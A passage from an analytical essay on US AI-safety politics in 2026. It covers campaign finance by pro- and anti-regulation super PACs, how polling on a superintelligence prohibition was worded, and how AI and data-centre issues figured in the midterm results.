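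Dean Ball has warned that campaigns like the Institute's could make AI safety a partisan issue. If only one party supports safety rules, the other can undo them after the next election, as President Trump did when he revoked President Biden's order on AI. Companies would have less reason to prepare for rules that might last only four years.

So far American politicians have mostly competed to look tough on AI. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) gives two examples. A Trump-backed super PAC, a campaign group that can spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates, attacked Democrats in 2026 over their links to data centres. Florida's Republican attorney general advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI. The FRONTIER Act, the main bipartisan bill on leading AI systems, has a Republican and a Democratic sponsor. Ball's warning could still come true now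 that one party controls Congress, because Republicans will have a new reason to oppose whatever Democrats pass.

### Populists, Bannon and the missing companies

The Institute's language has become more populist since it began to call its cause "pro-human". After the midterms, Kleinman, its head of US policy, said that the "AI reckoning is here" and that voters had rebuked candidates who "took money from Silicon Valley". He also accused AI companies of forcing data centres on "unwilling communities".

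One complaint about this style is that it insults people the Institute needs, including employees who privately agree with it. A more serious problem is that it may recruit people to a different cause. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, sorts American AI politics into six groups and separates the safety camp from the "AI Populists", who believe the problem is who controls AI, not the technology. They should be satisfied once elected officials or workers are in charge. The Institute thinks nobody could stay in charge of a superintelligence, so a public takeover of OpenAI would not address its main argument. The two groups can campaign together against the companies, but they would split as soon as a government proposed to build superintelligence itself.

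The alliance with Steve Bannon raises the same difficulty on the political right. Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, signed the Superintelligence Statement. Janssen (2026), in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, writes that the backlash against AI is "creating strange bedfellows across the nation". Some critics dislike that appearing on such a list makes him look more respectable. His presence may also deter people who agree with the Statement but don't want their names beside his.

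There are two good replies. First, agreement between people who otherwise oppose each other is better evidence of broad support than agreement among friends. Second, the Institute wants an agreement between the United States and China, and it needs support from the right to get one. An ordinary bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and a formal treaty needs two thirds of the senators voting, which is 67 if all of them vote. With 55 or 56 Democrats in the new Senate, a bill needs four or five Republicans, and a treaty with China would need 11 or 12. This doesn't show that Bannon can win over any of those senators.

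Critics also complain that the Institute kept the AI industry out of the drafting of the Pro-Human Declaration. That was reasonable if the Declaration is a list of demands, since a union doesn't invite the employer to help write its demands, and companies already have plenty of ways to make themselves heard. It was less wise if the Institute wanted text that could become law. One principle forbids systems designed so that they can "autonomously self-improve", and legislators will eventually have to ask people at the companies, who know best, where ordinary software development ends and self-improvement begins.

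### Who has the money

The Institute says it turned to politics because its opponents had so much to spend. The largest of them is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants light regulation and a single national law overriding the states' rules. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Gage reports another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

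The network's main rival is Public First, which wants stronger safeguards and has received $40 million from Anthropic. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors before the midterms. That total includes Anthropic's money, so not all of it went toward opposing regulation.

| Money | Amount |
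|---|---|
| Buterin's tokens, as the Institute sold them | about $500 million |
| The Institute's advertising campaign | up to $8 million |
| Raised by Leading the Future and its affiliates by April 2026 | more than $140 million |
| Spent on candidates by industry-side super PACs, to 6 November | $27.9 million |
| Spent on candidates by safety and populist super PACs, to 6 November | $44.4 million |

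The last two rows come from a tracker that Gage cites. A different tracker, which Stan uses, puts the combined total at $79 million.

On April's figures, the industry could outspend the Institute's advertising more than seventeen times over. By the final figures, however, groups that wanted tougher rules had spent about 60 per cent more on candidates than groups that wanted lighter ones. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million unspent, which still leaves a large gap between what it raised and what it spent on candidates. Some of that gap will be issue advertising, staff and lobbying, which the tracker doesn't count, and early fundraising totals sometimes include money that has only been promised.

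American law bars charities such as the Institute from supporting candidates, so none of the $44.4 million is the Institute's own. Much of it came from Anthropic and its staff. The best-funded opposition to the accelerationists therefore depends on a company that Tegmark and Aguirre want people to oppose. Public First also backed some of the winners who promised to regulate AI, which makes Kleinman's remark about candidates who took Silicon Valley's money awkward too.

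The Institute is also hardly poor. Its one gift from Buterin was worth more than three times what Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised by April, although it has to fund many kinds of work over many years. If big money in politics is dangerous whatever its purpose, as Buterin thinks, the Institute can't excuse itself by pointing to an opponent with more money.

Campaign spending on AI achieved little for either side. In June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million in a New York Democratic primary to defeat Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The same month, Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the super PACs were changing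 their tactics in response to a backlash from both parties.

### What the polls measure

The Institute defends its campaigning partly by saying the public already agrees with it. In its poll of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, 64 per cent said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent wanted fast development without regulation. In its February 2026 poll of 1,004 likely voters, 69 per cent supported the prohibition.

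Both samples are large enough that chance alone would rarely move a result by more than about two points in the first poll or three in the second. But likely voters differ from adults in general, and the questions differed too, so the rise from 64 to 69 per cent doesn't show that support is growing.

The poll's wording matters more, because the 64 per cent combines people who would never allow superintelligence with people who would allow it once it was safe, and these groups might disagree strongly about a real law. The 5 per cent is low partly because that option describes development with no regulation, which few people want for any product. Almost a third of the sample chose neither position, and the Institute's summary gives them little space.

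The February poll gave people pairs of statements and asked them to choose the one closer to their own view. This has an advantage over asking whether they agree with a single statement, because some people will agree with nearly anything a pollster reads out. But whoever pays for the poll writes both statements, and can pair a sensible one with a reckless one.

People may also answer a question about safety differently once it mentions a drawback. In January 2003 the Pew Research Center asked Americans if they favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule, and 68 per cent did. When the question added that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties, support fell to 43 per cent. A poll on superintelligence that mentioned slower progress on cures, or China going ahead alone, might show a similar drop. There is some evidence that the drop would be smaller. In a 2025 Gallup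 survey, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, although rules are easier to support than a prohibition.

Independent polls disagree much more about how strongly people feel. Hashim and colleagues collected two from October 2026, and Gage cites an exit poll:

| Poll | What it asked | Who chose AI |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times and Siena | The most important issue for your vote, in your own words | under 0.5 per cent |
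| Reuters and Ipsos | The most important problem facing the country | 3 per cent |
| NBC exit poll | Whether AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in your vote | 56 per cent |

These results are compatible, because most people name the economy or another long-standing worry when asked for one issue, and most also say AI matters to them when asked about it directly. The exit poll also put AI and data centres in one question, so it counted people who were angry about their electricity bills and had never thought about superintelligence.

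Brad Carson, who leads Public First, argues that small numbers of people can matter in politics if they care enough. He has a point, but in a House race with 300,000 voters, half a per cent is only 1,500 people. If all of them switched sides because of AI, the margin would move by 3,000 votes, or one percentage point.

None of these questions shows what people are afraid of. The Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion about AI, found that extinction ranked lowest among the public's worries. This is consistent with the Institute's polls, because someone can want superintelligence prohibited to protect jobs. But it means that not all of the 69 per cent accept the Institute's argument, and some would drop their support if a government promised to protect their jobs another way.

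### The midterms

In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress by large margins, and people on several sides of the AI dispute claimed part of the credit. Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger about data centres helped Democrats win. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* also attributes the victories partly to anxiety about AI. But Shakeel Hashim, who writes about AI policy for the publication Transformer, thinks AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026).

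The results for candidates support Hashim's argument. Public First backed Democrats and Republicans who wanted stronger safeguards. Of these candidates, Gage lists four Democrats who won, four Republicans who lost, and one Republican who won, Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. If voters had chosen mainly on AI, candidates with similar support should have done about equally well in both parties. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future, which favours lighter regulation, supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz. He beat the Republican supported by Public First in a year when voters were supposedly punishing the industry.

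Two populist groups appear to have a better record, because all ten candidates they opposed in the general election lost. But most of those candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the groups' money from that of the national swing. Leading the Future lost every competitive general-election race it entered. Hashim counts one such race, in South Carolina, and Gage counts three. These defeats call for the same caution, because every losing candidate Gage names was a Republican.

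The ballot measures are better evidence because voters had no party labels to guide them. They opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states. This is a striking result for a campaign against AI infrastructure, but people were voting on noise, water, land and power bills. The winner in South Carolina, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline".

Those votes may slow AI down more than anything the Institute has done. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs has warned that short-term bans could affect about 45 per cent of the planned expansion of American data centres. Local bans apply only in America, would not slow China, contain no safety test, and can push the same chips to another state or country, though someone who wants more time for safety research might welcome the delay. This kind of slowdown is close to what Buterin means by unintended outcomes, although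 the Institute is only one of many groups that encouraged it.

Hashim and colleagues mention a campaign advertisement in Montana in which the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might cause human extinction, but this was unusual. For almost half of the key races, the Democrats' House campaign committee published suggested messages that mentioned AI and data centres, and these focused on tax breaks for developers. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, likewise says that candidates campaigned on lost jobs, utility bills and children's use of chatbots.

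The elections give little support to the fear that campaigning against AI companies would ruin the chances of regulating them. WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda in January, with hearings and subpoenas about how companies test their models and monitor them after release. Hashim now expects Congress to pass a law within months requiring safety standards, testing and official approval for the most powerful models. He thinks legislators will fear the industry's super PACs less than before, and that even Trump might sign it.

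It is unclear how much the Institute contributed. Democrats could have won as easily without it, and rising electricity prices would have angered voters even if Tegmark had written no letters. The law that Hashim expects would resemble the licensing scheme that Tegmark offered in his debate with Ball, which suggests that the Institute's moderate proposals have moved closer to becoming law, but there is no similar sign for the prohibition. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) speaks for the Democrats who sponsor AI bills, and the mandate she claims from the midterms is for guardrails.

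The new majority may not stay united long enough to go further. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) point out in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that very different kinds of Democrats won and that they agree on little about AI. They also argue that the party will keep voters' support only if its AI policies change how those voters feel in their daily lives. A limit on electricity prices might do that before 2028. A prohibition on superintelligence would prevent something voters have never seen, so they could not easily tell whether it had made a difference.
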